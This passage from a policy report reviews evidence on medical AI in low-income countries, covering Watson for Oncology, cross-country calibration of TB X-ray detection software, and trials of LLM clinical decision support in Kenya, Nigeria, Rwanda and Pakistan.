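Developers can reply that they could not offer a free service to hundreds of millions of people if they had to insure every answer. That is probably true, and many people would lose useful advice if the services closed. This is a good reason not to ban general chatbots, but it does not justify putting one into a national health programme on the same terms.

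### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology was an early example of hospitals relying on a developer. The program read a cancer patient's records and ranked possible treatments. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained it, and IBM sold it to hospitals in countries including India, China, South Korea and Thailand.

Watson does not appear to have had FDA clearance, although Abulibdeh and colleagues present it as a product that went abroad after receiving it. IBM treated Watson as decision support, and in 2017 the health news site STAT reported that the company had lobbied for the exemption for such software that Congress passed in 2016. Watson is therefore a poor example of a misleading FDA approval. Foreign hospitals trusted IBM's marketing and the reputation of a famous American hospital.

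Watson often disagreed with local doctors. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite studies in which its advice matched theirs in 33% of cases in Denmark and in 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. The Chinese study also found 96% agreement on ovarian cancer, so the rate varied widely by disease. Disagreement does not prove that Watson was wrong. Chinese doctors often treat stomach cancer with S-1, a drug not approved in the United States, and a program trained in New York was unlikely to suggest it. Finding out whose advice was better would have required a trial comparing patient outcomes, and IBM had sold Watson without one.

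In 2018 STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson, IBM's cancer treatment program. Doctors had trained Watson partly on invented patients, and for some cancers they had used only a few patients. IBM later stopped selling the program.

The Danish hospital dropped Watson after comparing the system's advice with that of its own oncologists. The comparison cost far less than a full review and was enough to stop a bad purchase, which supports the case for short local tests. But it required oncologists, so a hospital that bought Watson because it had none could not have run the same test.

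### Conflicting interests and missing recourse

Anyone who relies on developers has to take into account that they want to sell their products, as IBM did with Watson. Defenders of the present arrangements can reply that everyone who might set the standard has interests, including ministers and national regulators. A developer also has a reputation to protect, since a scandal in Rwanda would hurt its sales in richer countries. But the threat of scandal protects patients only if somebody discovers the harm and publishes it, and bad advice to one patient in a remote clinic seldom becomes a scandal.

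Funders have a milder conflict of interest. The Gates Foundation does not profit when a clinic uses AI, but it has promised to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028, which gives it a reason to keep going when early results are doubtful. It could pay an independent group, preferably one chosen with the health ministry, to evaluate the tools, so that it funds the expertise without judging its own success. It could also agree beforehand which results would halt the programme.

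Patients also have little recourse if a foreign approval turns out to be wrong. The FDA does not answer to patients outside the United States and has no duty to consider how a product performs in Kenyan clinics. Patients can at least challenge their own government in court. Kenyan petitioners, including a senator, did this when they contested the health agreement with the United States over data sharing and national sovereignty. The court had to hear their arguments before it dismissed the case.

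A large buyer could give patients some of the protection they lack. The Global Fund could refuse to pay for software unless the developer agreed to tell every customer about known faults, supply the corrected version for free and answer claims in the courts of the country where the patient lives. A small ministry might not get those terms alone, but a company hoping to sell to dozens of grant-funded programmes would have good reason to accept them. These terms would not cover a nurse's use of a free chatbot, because the only contract is between the nurse and the chatbot's maker.

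## Do test results from one country hold in another?

All five positions depend partly on whether software is as accurate in Malawi as it was in the study its maker submitted. If it is, one good assessment can serve every country, whoever carries it out. If it isn't, somebody has to test it locally, and a ministry that skips the test is guessing at the software's accuracy, whatever WHO or the FDA has decided. The best evidence comes from TB software, because several groups have tested the same few products in different places and checked the scores against sputum tests.

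### The figures behind WHO's recommendation

WHO based its 2021 recommendation on three evaluations of three products. In screening, the software had a sensitivity of 90% to 92% and a specificity of 23% to 66%. The human readers had a sensitivity of 82% to 93% and a specificity of 14% to 63%. WHO published ranges because the evaluations' methods differed too much to combine the results into one average.

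The range for sensitivity is narrow because the evaluators fixed sensitivity in advance. The software only gives a score, so it has no sensitivity until someone chooses a cut-off. The evaluators already knew from the sputum tests who had TB, so they could set the cut-off at the score that about 90% of the TB patients exceeded. This made the comparison fairer, since a product with a low cut-off would otherwise have looked sensitive and one with a high cut-off specific. But it means that only the specificity was a finding, and the narrow range for sensitivity doesn't show that the software finds nine cases in ten wherever it is used.

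The specificity varied widely. In a clinic that screens 1,000 people, 20 of whom have TB, software with 66% specificity sends 333 people without TB for a sputum test, and software with 23% specificity sends 755. The clinic has to choose its cut-off before it knows who is ill. If it copies a cut-off from a study done elsewhere, its sensitivity and specificity may both differ from those the study reported.

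The human readers varied about as much as the software. A study in which experienced radiologists found 93% of cases is weak evidence of how many a general doctor who reads a few X-rays a week would find, so a country that preferred human readers would need local evidence too.

### Whether the best products stay the best

The first large comparison came from Viet Nam. Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021), in *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, tested the products on X-rays of 1,032 people from a mobile screening campaign in Ho Chi Minh City, 133 of whom had a positive sputum test. Two TB clinicians read the same images, and the more experienced one had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 42%. When the researchers set each product to that clinician's sensitivity, six of the 12 had a specificity close to the clinician's, and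 the worst had a specificity of 6%.

They also compared the products without choosing a cut-off, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with TB gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR each had an AUC of 0.82, and one product had an AUC of 0.50. Nine of the companies supplied the scores for their own products, so the test was not fully independent.

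*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on 3,901 adults who had come to clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Viet Nam after coughing for at least two weeks. At 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. Only CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR reached 70%, the minimum WHO wants from a test that decides which patients with symptoms need a sputum test. The same three products had led the Vietnamese comparison. *Comparative Study Evaluates AI Products for Detecting Tuberculosis on Chest X-Rays* (Hall, 2024) reports that INSIGHT CXR also did well in a 12-product comparison in South Africa, as did Nexus CXR, which neither of the other studies had included.

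A central test can apparently separate good products from poor ones, which supports using one assessor for many countries. The ranking among the good products is less consistent. Genki matched the expert in Viet Nam but missed WHO's target in the seven-country study. In a preliminary country-by-country analysis of five of the seven products, CAD4TB was the most accurate overall, but in Tanzania its specificity at 90% sensitivity was 48%, against 64% for qXR. A Tanzanian official who chose the product with the best overall accuracy would probably have bought one that was less accurate than qXR for Tanzanian patients.

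### The same software at different cut-offs

The preliminary analysis also used one cut-off for all seven countries. For CAD4TB, a score of about 36 out of 100 gave 90% sensitivity overall, 80% in Tanzania and more than 95% in the best country. Some of that spread could be due to chance, because each country contributed only part of the sample. Tanzanian patients also tended to have fewer bacteria in their sputum, which suggests milder disease that is harder to see on an X-ray.

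The difference is much larger when people are tested in the community rather than in a clinic. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies that had looked for TB in South African communities, and compared 501 people with TB and 938 without it. Finding 90% of the cases required lowering the cut-off to 5, whereas the developer's setting is 50.

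| Tests of CAD4TB version 7 | People tested | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worodria and colleagues | Clinic patients with a cough, seven countries | 36 | 90% | 74% |
| The same study, South Africa only | Clinic patients with a cough | 36 | 93% | 72% |
| Scott and colleagues | People in South African communities | 5 | 90% | 45% |
| Codlin and colleagues | People in a Vietnamese screening campaign | 47 | 95.5% | 45% |

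The two South African rows are the most instructive because the country and the software version are the same. People who go to a clinic with a cough tend to have more advanced disease, while many of those found by community screening feel well and have only faint changes on their X-rays. Test results can therefore differ between settings within a country as well as between countries. A health ministry that tested its software in the capital's main hospital would still not know what cut-off to use for screening in villages.

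Results vary between studies partly because researchers chose whom to test in different ways. In the Vietnamese campaign, a radiologist read the X-rays first, and mainly people with suspicious images gave sputum. People with TB but a normal-looking X-ray were unlikely to enter the collection, which makes the software look more sensitive than it is. Codlin and colleagues, who used images from the same city in their 2025 study of software versions, acknowledge that such collections can't show which cut-off a programme should use.

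Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, had a similar problem in Uganda. They screened 52,835 people with qXR, which gives scores from 0 to 1, and for most of the study they asked for sputum from everyone who scored at least 0.1. The other 43,886 people gave no sputum, so the researchers had to assume how many of them had TB. If one in 1,000 of them had it (about 44 people), the maker's cut-off of 0.5 found 79% of all cases. If three in 1,000 had it (about 132 people), the cut-off found only 66%.

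On the first assumption, a cut-off of 0.1 found 90% of cases with a specificity of 84%, much higher than the 45% in South Africa. The studies used different products, but their participants also differed. The Ugandan team invited passers-by at markets and bus stops, most of whom had clear lungs, and only about 1% reported having had TB before. Most participants in the South African studies had symptoms, a risk factor or an abnormal X-ray.

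### Patients whose X-rays are harder to read

TB often forms fewer cavities in people with HIV, which makes it harder to see. In the South African communities, the AUC was 0.76 for people with HIV and 0.85 for people without it. Worodria and colleagues found that adjusting the cut-off to the population improved results for most groups, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over, or people with previous TB.

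Adjusting the cut-off fails for these groups because it can only reduce one kind of error by increasing another. If many sick and healthy people get the same scores, a cut-off low enough to find 90% of the sick will also flag a large share of the healthy. In the preliminary analysis, the best product for people with HIV had a specificity of 53% at 90% sensitivity, meaning it wrongly flagged 47% of those without the disease.

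The problem was worse at a clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, for people with advanced HIV disease. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* reports that, at the national cut-off of 0.5, the software detected 58 of the 116 patients whom doctors diagnosed with TB. Doctors made some of those diagnoses without finding the bacteria, so the true sensitivity is uncertain. Even so, sending home everyone who scored below the cut-off would have been a serious risk.

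A regulator can't predict a product's accuracy from the national HIV rate alone, because a high rate does not always mean poor results. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a review, describes a study of 1,392 adults with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa, 48% of whom had HIV. In that study, CAD4TB had a specificity of 68% at 90% sensitivity, close to WHO's target.

Earlier TB leaves scars that software can mistake for active disease. In the Vietnamese comparison, the AUC of qXR fell from 0.86 among people who had never had TB to 0.73 among those who had, and six of the seven best products showed a significant drop. CAD4TB was less accurate in people aged 55 or over. For Genki, the AUC was 0.81 with one make of X-ray machine and 0.72 with another, though the two machines were also used on rather different groups of people. Only two of the 1,032 participants had HIV, so a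 ministry in southern Africa could not use the study to judge how accurate the products are in people with HIV, one of its main concerns.

One possible remedy is to use different cut-offs for different groups. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues calculated the score at which 2% of people in each group would test positive for TB. It was 0.53 for men aged 40 or over and 0.89 for women of that age. Under this rule, a man of 45 who scored 0.6 would get a sputum test and a woman of 45 who scored 0.8 would not. She would be less likely to have TB despite her higher score, although the rule looks unfair. Separate cut-offs by age and sex found only slightly more cases than a single cut-off with the same specificity (76.9% compared with 75.0%). A busy clinic might reasonably decide that finding two more of every 100 TB cases was not worth the complication.

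### When the software changes

Accuracy can also change from one year to the next in the same clinic. Codlin and colleagues ran an older and a newer version of INSIGHT CXR on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive sputum test. They found the cut-off at which the old version caught about 90% of cases, then applied it to the new version.

| Version and cut-off | Cases found | Cases missed | People sent for a sputum test | Specificity |
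|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 253 | 27 | 1,568 | 46% |
| New version, 0.217 | 270 | 10 | 2,138 | 23% |
| New version, 0.480 | 253 | 27 | 1,633 | 43% |

The new version of the software gave nearly everybody a higher score. At the old cut-off it found 17 more cases, but the programme would have needed 570 more sputum tests to confirm them, or about 34 for each extra case. At WHO's assumed price of $13 a test, each extra case would have cost about $436. Some programmes would willingly pay that, but others would run out of tests and might not realise that the update was the reason. Raising the cut-off to 0.480 restored the software's earlier performance almost exactly.

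The new version had a slightly higher AUC than the old one (0.78 against 0.76), but the improvement came at cut-offs that would miss more than a quarter of cases, which few screening programmes would choose. At the cut-offs clinics use, the update made little difference except to change what a given score meant. An assessor who looked only at the AUC would have approved the update as an improvement.

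Developers could prevent much of this trouble by saying what has changed in each new version of their software. Codlin and colleagues point out that companies usually rename a TB laboratory test when they improve it, but keep the same name for new versions of software and say little about the changes. A programme needs to recalibrate the software if the model has been retrained, but not if the interface has only been made faster, and it can't tell which has happened unless the company says so.

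### How a programme sets its own cut-off

WHO's calibration toolkit is for programmes that have already decided to use the software. WHO describes a study that a TB programme can run itself, roughly as follows:

1. The programme decides where it will use the software and on whom. Patients in a city hospital, miners at a health centre and villagers in a screening campaign may each need a separate study.
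2. It chooses between enrolling everyone who comes for screening and using stored X-rays. It can also combine the two, for example by using old records for the TB cases and recruiting new people without TB.
3. It works out how many people it needs. The 6,900 people already mentioned, for a place where 2% have TB, are enough to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points. Where 20% have the disease, 690 would do, and where only 0.5% have it, the study needs 27,600.
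4. Everyone gets a digital X-ray, a software score and a sputum test. People with low scores must give sputum too, because otherwise nobody would learn how many cases the software misses.
5. Staff enter the results into WHO's online tool, with the size of the population, the share of people who have TB and the price of a test. For every possible cut-off, the tool estimates how many cases the programme would find and miss, how many healthy people it would test, and the cost per case found.
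6. The programme chooses a cut-off.

At $13 each, sputum tests for 6,900 people would cost $89,700, though a programme with suitable stored records might need no new tests. A study of 1,600 people at two sites, each able to do ten tests a day, would take four months. If the programme also wants a separate cut-off for people with HIV, it needs enough people with and without TB in that group. It ought to repeat the work whenever a new software version changes the scores, which few programmes can afford. Codlin and colleagues mention a cheaper approach, which is to start with a provisional cut-off and adjust it as sputum results come in.

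The national TB programme, or whoever else runs the screening, chooses the cut-off in the last step. WHO supplies the method, and the developer may suggest a default. The toolkit reports Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and the cut-off with the highest index is the most balanced in a purely arithmetical sense. But the index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one of specificity, although a person whose TB is missed may die, while a healthy person who is flagged only has to give a sputum sample. The index also doesn't account for how many tests the laboratory can do. WHO therefore advises programmes to consider their own priorities as well.

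Calibration finds the best available setting for a product, but even that setting may perform badly. In the South African communities, no cut-off gave CAD4TB both 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. A programme that gets such a result should consider whether to use the software at all, though it may still be worth using. Scott and colleagues estimated that finding a case and starting treatment cost $4,698 if everybody took a sputum test, and $2,207 to $3,745 if only people flagged by the software did, though the cheaper approach found fewer cases.

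### Why a more sensitive setting can find fewer cases

Higher sensitivity may not always mean that more patients are found, as an invented example shows. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 2% of whom have TB, and can afford 2,200 sputum tests. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the sputum test is always right.

| | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
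| Specificity | 60% | 80% |
| People with TB whom the software flags | 180 | 160 |
| Healthy people whom the software flags | 3,920 | 1,960 |
| Total flagged | 4,100 | 2,120 |
| Sputum tests done | 2,200 | 2,120 |
| Cases found | 97 | 160 |

With the sensitive setting, the software flags 4,100 people, but the programme can test only 2,200 of them. If it picks them at random, it tests about 54% of the flagged people who have TB and finds 97 of the 200 cases. The stricter setting misses twice as many people with TB, but the programme can test everyone flagged and so finds 160 cases, 63 more than with the sensitive setting.

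The programme could avoid the loss without changing the cut-off by testing people in order of score, highest first. This has the same effect as raising the cut-off until the number of flagged people matches the number of tests. Clinics that send people for testing as they arrive can't do this because they don't know who will come in later that week.

The sensitive setting becomes the better choice once the programme can afford about 3,650 tests, and with 4,100 it finds all 180 cases among the people it flags. The stricter setting finds 160 cases at about 13 tests each, while each of the 20 extra cases takes another 99 tests. Whether to pay for those tests or spend the money elsewhere is a health budget decision.

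This is a strong argument against letting an outsider set the cut-off. In this example, a donor's seemingly careful requirement that every programme run its software at 90% sensitivity would leave 63 more people with TB undiagnosed.

### Language models in other languages and health systems

A large language model has no cut-off to adjust, which makes poor results in a new setting harder to correct. It must interpret the question correctly, account for which diseases are common locally, and recommend drugs and tests that the clinic has. IBM's Watson, an earlier system, advised doctors in China to use drugs or tests they did not have.

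Developers have long tested medical models on American licensing exams. AfriMed-QA was an attempt at an African equivalent, with about 15,000 questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries. AfriMed-QA tested 30 models and found that they did worse on the African multiple-choice questions than on American ones. General models did better than those specialised in medicine, and models small enough to run on a clinic's own equipment had difficulty passing. That last result matters most where the internet is unreliable. But the questions were all in English, and unlike a real patient's account, an exam question presents the relevant facts already selected.

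Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, came closer to ordinary practice. They asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda about the kinds of patient they see. Rwandan general practitioners and nurses answered the questions, and so did five models. Experts then graded the answers to about 500 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, including whether the answer left out something important and whether it fitted the local context.

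Gemini 2 and GPT-4o scored highest, at about 4.5. All five models beat the local clinicians in English, and Gemini 2 outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. In Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored only 0.15 points lower on average and still beat the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron, which was built for medicine, scored 3.99 in English but gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda, a failure that a regulator relying on an English-language assessment would have missed.

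These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than real use. Nurses had rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recorded questions for reasons such as inaudible audio or missing information that a clinician would need. Linguists then corrected the transcripts. A health worker who speaks into a phone in a noisy room gets none of this help, and models may do worst on the kinds of questions the nurses rejected. The graders also seem to have liked the models' long, well-organised answers, while the clinicians wrote briefly and lost marks for omissions. A model could also average 4.5 and still occasionally give an answer that could kill someone. Finally, the graders judged different questions in English and Kinyarwanda, so the questions may explain part of the gap between the languages.

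Meditron dates from 2023 and the other four models from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have since come out. There seems to be no comparable test of the 2026 models in Kinyarwanda. The newer models probably do better in both English and Kinyarwanda, but a higher score in English doesn't show how much the gap has narrowed. Companies can also change the model behind a chatbot without its users noticing.

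Rwanda could test each new model fairly cheaply because it now has the questions. The study paid its graders $9.17 per assessment, so having two people grade 500 answers would cost about $9,200 per model. A country without such a collection would first have to make one, and Rwanda's would be only partly useful. Malaria questions from Rwanda might work in Burundi once translated, but Nigeria has different guidelines, different drugs in stock and hundreds of other languages.

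### What one assessment can cover

Supporters of reliance point out that one assessor can check a developer's test data and its control of new versions on behalf of every country. A given version of the software also gives the same image the same score everywhere. The comparisons of TB software suggest that a shared test can also screen out the worst products. It can reveal recurring weaknesses to every buyer, such as difficulty with scars from earlier TB, but it can't predict how large the effect will be in a given district.

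A country needs local evidence to set the cut-off, estimate how many false alarms it will produce and check how the clinic's own X-ray machine affects the results. For a language model, it needs evidence on how the model performs with the languages patients and staff speak, the national treatment guidelines and the drugs in stock. WHO's draft prequalification specification asks for images from at least two of its six regions, which isn't enough to settle these questions for any one country.

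It is unclear whether every country has to do all of this itself. Two countries with similar patients and the same machines might be able to share a calibration, but nobody has shown how similar they would have to be. WHO lists how accuracy varies with patients' characteristics among the subjects that need more research. A suitable study would run one version of each product at, say, 20 clinics in different countries and give every patient a sputum test regardless of the software's score. Researchers would use ten of the clinics to work out how accuracy depends on age, HIV, earlier TB, severity of disease and type of machine, then predict the software's sensitivity and specificity at the other ten before looking at the results there. If the predictions were within about five percentage points of the results, a ministry could take its cut-off from a table and check it with a small sample.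 If they were often wrong by 15 points, each programme would need its own study.

By WHO's sample sizes, a study in 20 clinics where 20% of patients have TB would need about 13,800 people in total, which a large funder could easily pay for. The same study in communities where 2% have TB would need 138,000. Researchers could reduce the cost by testing everyone with a high score and only a random sample of the rest. In Uganda, testing sputum from 5,000 of the people with the lowest scores would have found about five cases under one of the team's assumptions and about 15 under the other. That difference would probably have been enough to show whether the maker's cut-off missed a fifth of all cases or a third.

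## Do tools that pass their tests improve patients' care?

Judging a tool against local care requires knowing how good that care is and whether the tool improves it. Accuracy tests can't show either. A language model may answer clinical questions better than a nurse without helping the nurse's patients, because she ignores its advice or because they would have recovered anyway. Researchers have only recently begun to test in real clinics whether these tools help patients. When PATH (2025) announced a randomised trial of an LLM in Kenya, it counted just three earlier randomised trials of AI decision tools in Africa.

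### How good care is now

Many patients in poorer countries reach a clinic but get the wrong treatment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had reached the health system. If that is roughly right, poor care causes more of these deaths than lack of access to care.

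Kenya relies heavily on clinical officers, who train for three years and see patients on their own. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to national treatment guidelines is about 40% across the country. In Malawi, researchers followed adults who had come to a city clinic with a cough and received its usual care. Eight weeks later, 2.7% of those they tested had undiagnosed, untreated HIV.

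The most detailed measurements come from *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers with three-year diplomas examined patients and wrote care plans. A doctor then examined and treated the same patients, and later graded the plans. The doctors found at least one error in 64% of the plans and thought 9% of the plans could cause lasting harm or death. The health workers would have ordered malaria tests for 54% of patients, and the doctors for 24%. Only about 3% of patients had malaria, and the doctors missed hardly any more cases than the health workers.

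These figures probably exaggerate how badly the health workers practise. The doctors could see test results that the health workers did not have, and in 77% of cases the health workers said they would normally have referred the patient to a doctor. But in a village with no doctor, the health worker's plan might be all the patient got.

Care clearly could be better, but AI is only one way to improve it, and a fair local comparison has to include others. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which posting one extra doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria improved care and patients' health. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reports that simple computerised reminders and other work to improve quality raised its adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, before it used any AI.

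### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda's clinics are also where researchers have studied an LLM most thoroughly. Each time a clinical officer finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o for checking and shows a coloured signal. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the officer may open or ignore. Red interrupts with a warning that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer still makes the decision.

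From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in 15 clinics, in a study covering 39,849 visits. For the main results, physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool graded records from a random sample of visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). About 29% of visits had a diagnostic error with the tool, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%.

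The tool reduced errors much less on its own. During the first month, when clinicians had training but little encouragement, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. A ministry that installed the same software without this effort would probably not get the same results.

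The graders also often disagreed with each other. Two physicians judging whether the same visit contained a treatment error had an agreement score of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so it doesn't explain the improvement. The graders saw only the notes, which is a more serious problem. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end of the study those with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit, against 490 for the others. A clinician who had always asked about a patient's allergies but now wrote down the answer would look more careful without having changed the patient's care.

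Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by clinicians without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients never answered the follow-up call.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who graded the records. All but one of the authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. They reported the weak result on patients' recovery openly, but a study with these ties needed an independent test.

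### No clear change in patients' health

Agweyu and colleagues began that test in 16 Penda clinics four days after the first study ended. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, which could mean a return visit with the same symptoms, a missed diagnosis, death or other outcomes in that range.

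Treatment failed slightly more often for patients whose clinician had the tool (102 of 4,693, or 2.2%) than for those whose clinician did not (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the researchers calculated an odds ratio of 0.77. Because treatment rarely failed, this ratio means about 23% fewer failures with the tool.

The most likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because sicker people go there, the group with more of its patients at those clinics will look worse. The invented figures below show how a tool that helps at each of two clinics can seem to do harm overall.

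| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The adjusted figure is the better guide because it largely compares patients within the same clinic, but it is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The results make an effect much larger than that very unlikely, but they can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

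The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. The senior author, Bilal Mateen of PATH, is also a critic of WHO's prequalification programme, and he told NPR that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. The trial's inconclusive main finding is more notable given these interests.

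Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, the national device regulator, decided that the tool fell outside its remit and never assessed it, although the tool was giving advice on thousands of patients. An ethics committee, two county governments and the national science commission did approve the research.

### Why better notes may not make patients healthier

The Kenyan physicians also graded 2,000 of the trial's records. Clinicians who had the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. For several reasons, these improvements might not lead to better health for patients two weeks later.

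Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with common conditions, including some that clear up by themselves. If a clinician wrongly prescribes an antibiotic for a cold, the patient recovers anyway. The harm, such as antibiotic resistance, appears later and often in somebody else.

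Other benefits may take years to appear. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool's yellow signal drew her attention to his fast heartbeat, she listened to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. The signal may have been very valuable to him, but if Njeri had sent him home, the missed defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days.

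The trial gives less support to the idea that long-term benefits will follow. High blood pressure is common, and treating it better benefits patients over years, but clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose it or start treatment. They were also no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever. The researchers mostly found no improvement when they counted particular decisions, even though the physicians who graded the plans in general saw one.

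The trial may also have understated what the tool can do. Penda already had unusually good systems for checking quality, and clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could learn from each other. Many of them had probably used the tool in the first study, when clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared. If some of the comparison group kept those habits, they were still benefiting from the tool. A rural clinic with weaker staff might gain more, or it might gain less if it has no electronic records, no laboratory and nobody to coach clinicians.

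### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

For the safety review, the Kenyan physicians examined 1,000 outputs linked to red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 40 as neutral. The other 42, about one in 24, were questionable, with 31 rated somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 plainly unsafe.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). In at least 521 of those, the clinician had set aside some or all of the advice, because only 195 cases involved following it fully. Since most of the advice was sound, the main problem was that clinicians often disregarded warnings they should have acted on.

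This is a problem for anyone who relies on human oversight to make a tool safe. Oversight is supposed to filter out bad advice and let good advice through, but here it blocked a lot of good advice. The result also suggests that a better model would not solve everything. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models, which would probably make fewer than 42 errors, but a clinician with a queue of patients can ignore a stronger model just as easily.

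The review covered only cases in which the tool raised an alarm. A green signal on a dangerous prescription could do more harm than a clumsy warning because it reassures the clinician. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about a third of the visits that ended with a green signal for treatment.

Six patients died during the trial and 27 went into hospital, and independent reviewers did not link any of these events to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms, but a trial of this size could miss rare ones. If none of 4,693 patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600. Penda handles 400,000 visits a year, so that rate would mean about 250 serious injuries annually.

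### What doctors who examined the patient thought

The Nigerian study tested whether people who read notes and people who examine patients judge an LLM the same way. A health worker drafted a care plan, an LLM commented on it, and the health worker could then revise it. The doctor who had examined the same patient graded the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Because the doctor treated every patient, the LLM could not harm anyone, but the study also could not measure the LLM's effect on patients' health.

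The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after consulting the LLM, and after 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. But the doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. Slightly fewer revised plans left out a needed medicine, but they contained more useless tests. Laboratory results also showed that, with the LLM's help, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and found no more disease.

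Three academic physicians also read the notes for 59 patients, whom the researchers chose because the doctors saw serious problems in the original plan or a large change in the revised one. The academics thought the LLM had reduced the share of these patients' plans with an error from 63% to about 48%, but the doctors who had met the patients saw no significant improvement. Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more treatment. The academics, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better, while the doctors may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the pills.

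Either way, this weakens the Kenyan evidence, whose most favourable results rely on physicians reading notes. The health workers in Kano were also poor at selecting advice. They followed about a third of the LLM's suggestions, and did only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. The LLM had only the information they gave it, so its advice couldn't take account of signs they had missed, such as a swollen liver. But when the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctors had recorded, its advice improved only enough to close a small part of the gap. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded the study, and one of the authors works for the company that runs the clinics.

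A trial in Pakistan had a much more favourable result, though it didn't measure patients' outcomes. LUMS, the university in Lahore whose researchers led it, reports that among the 58 doctors who took part, those who used GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, against 43% for those who used ordinary online resources. All of them had first received 20 hours of training, including on how to recognise the model's mistakes. The training may partly explain why they did better than the health workers in Kano, but they were also fully qualified doctors and were taking a test of reasoning.

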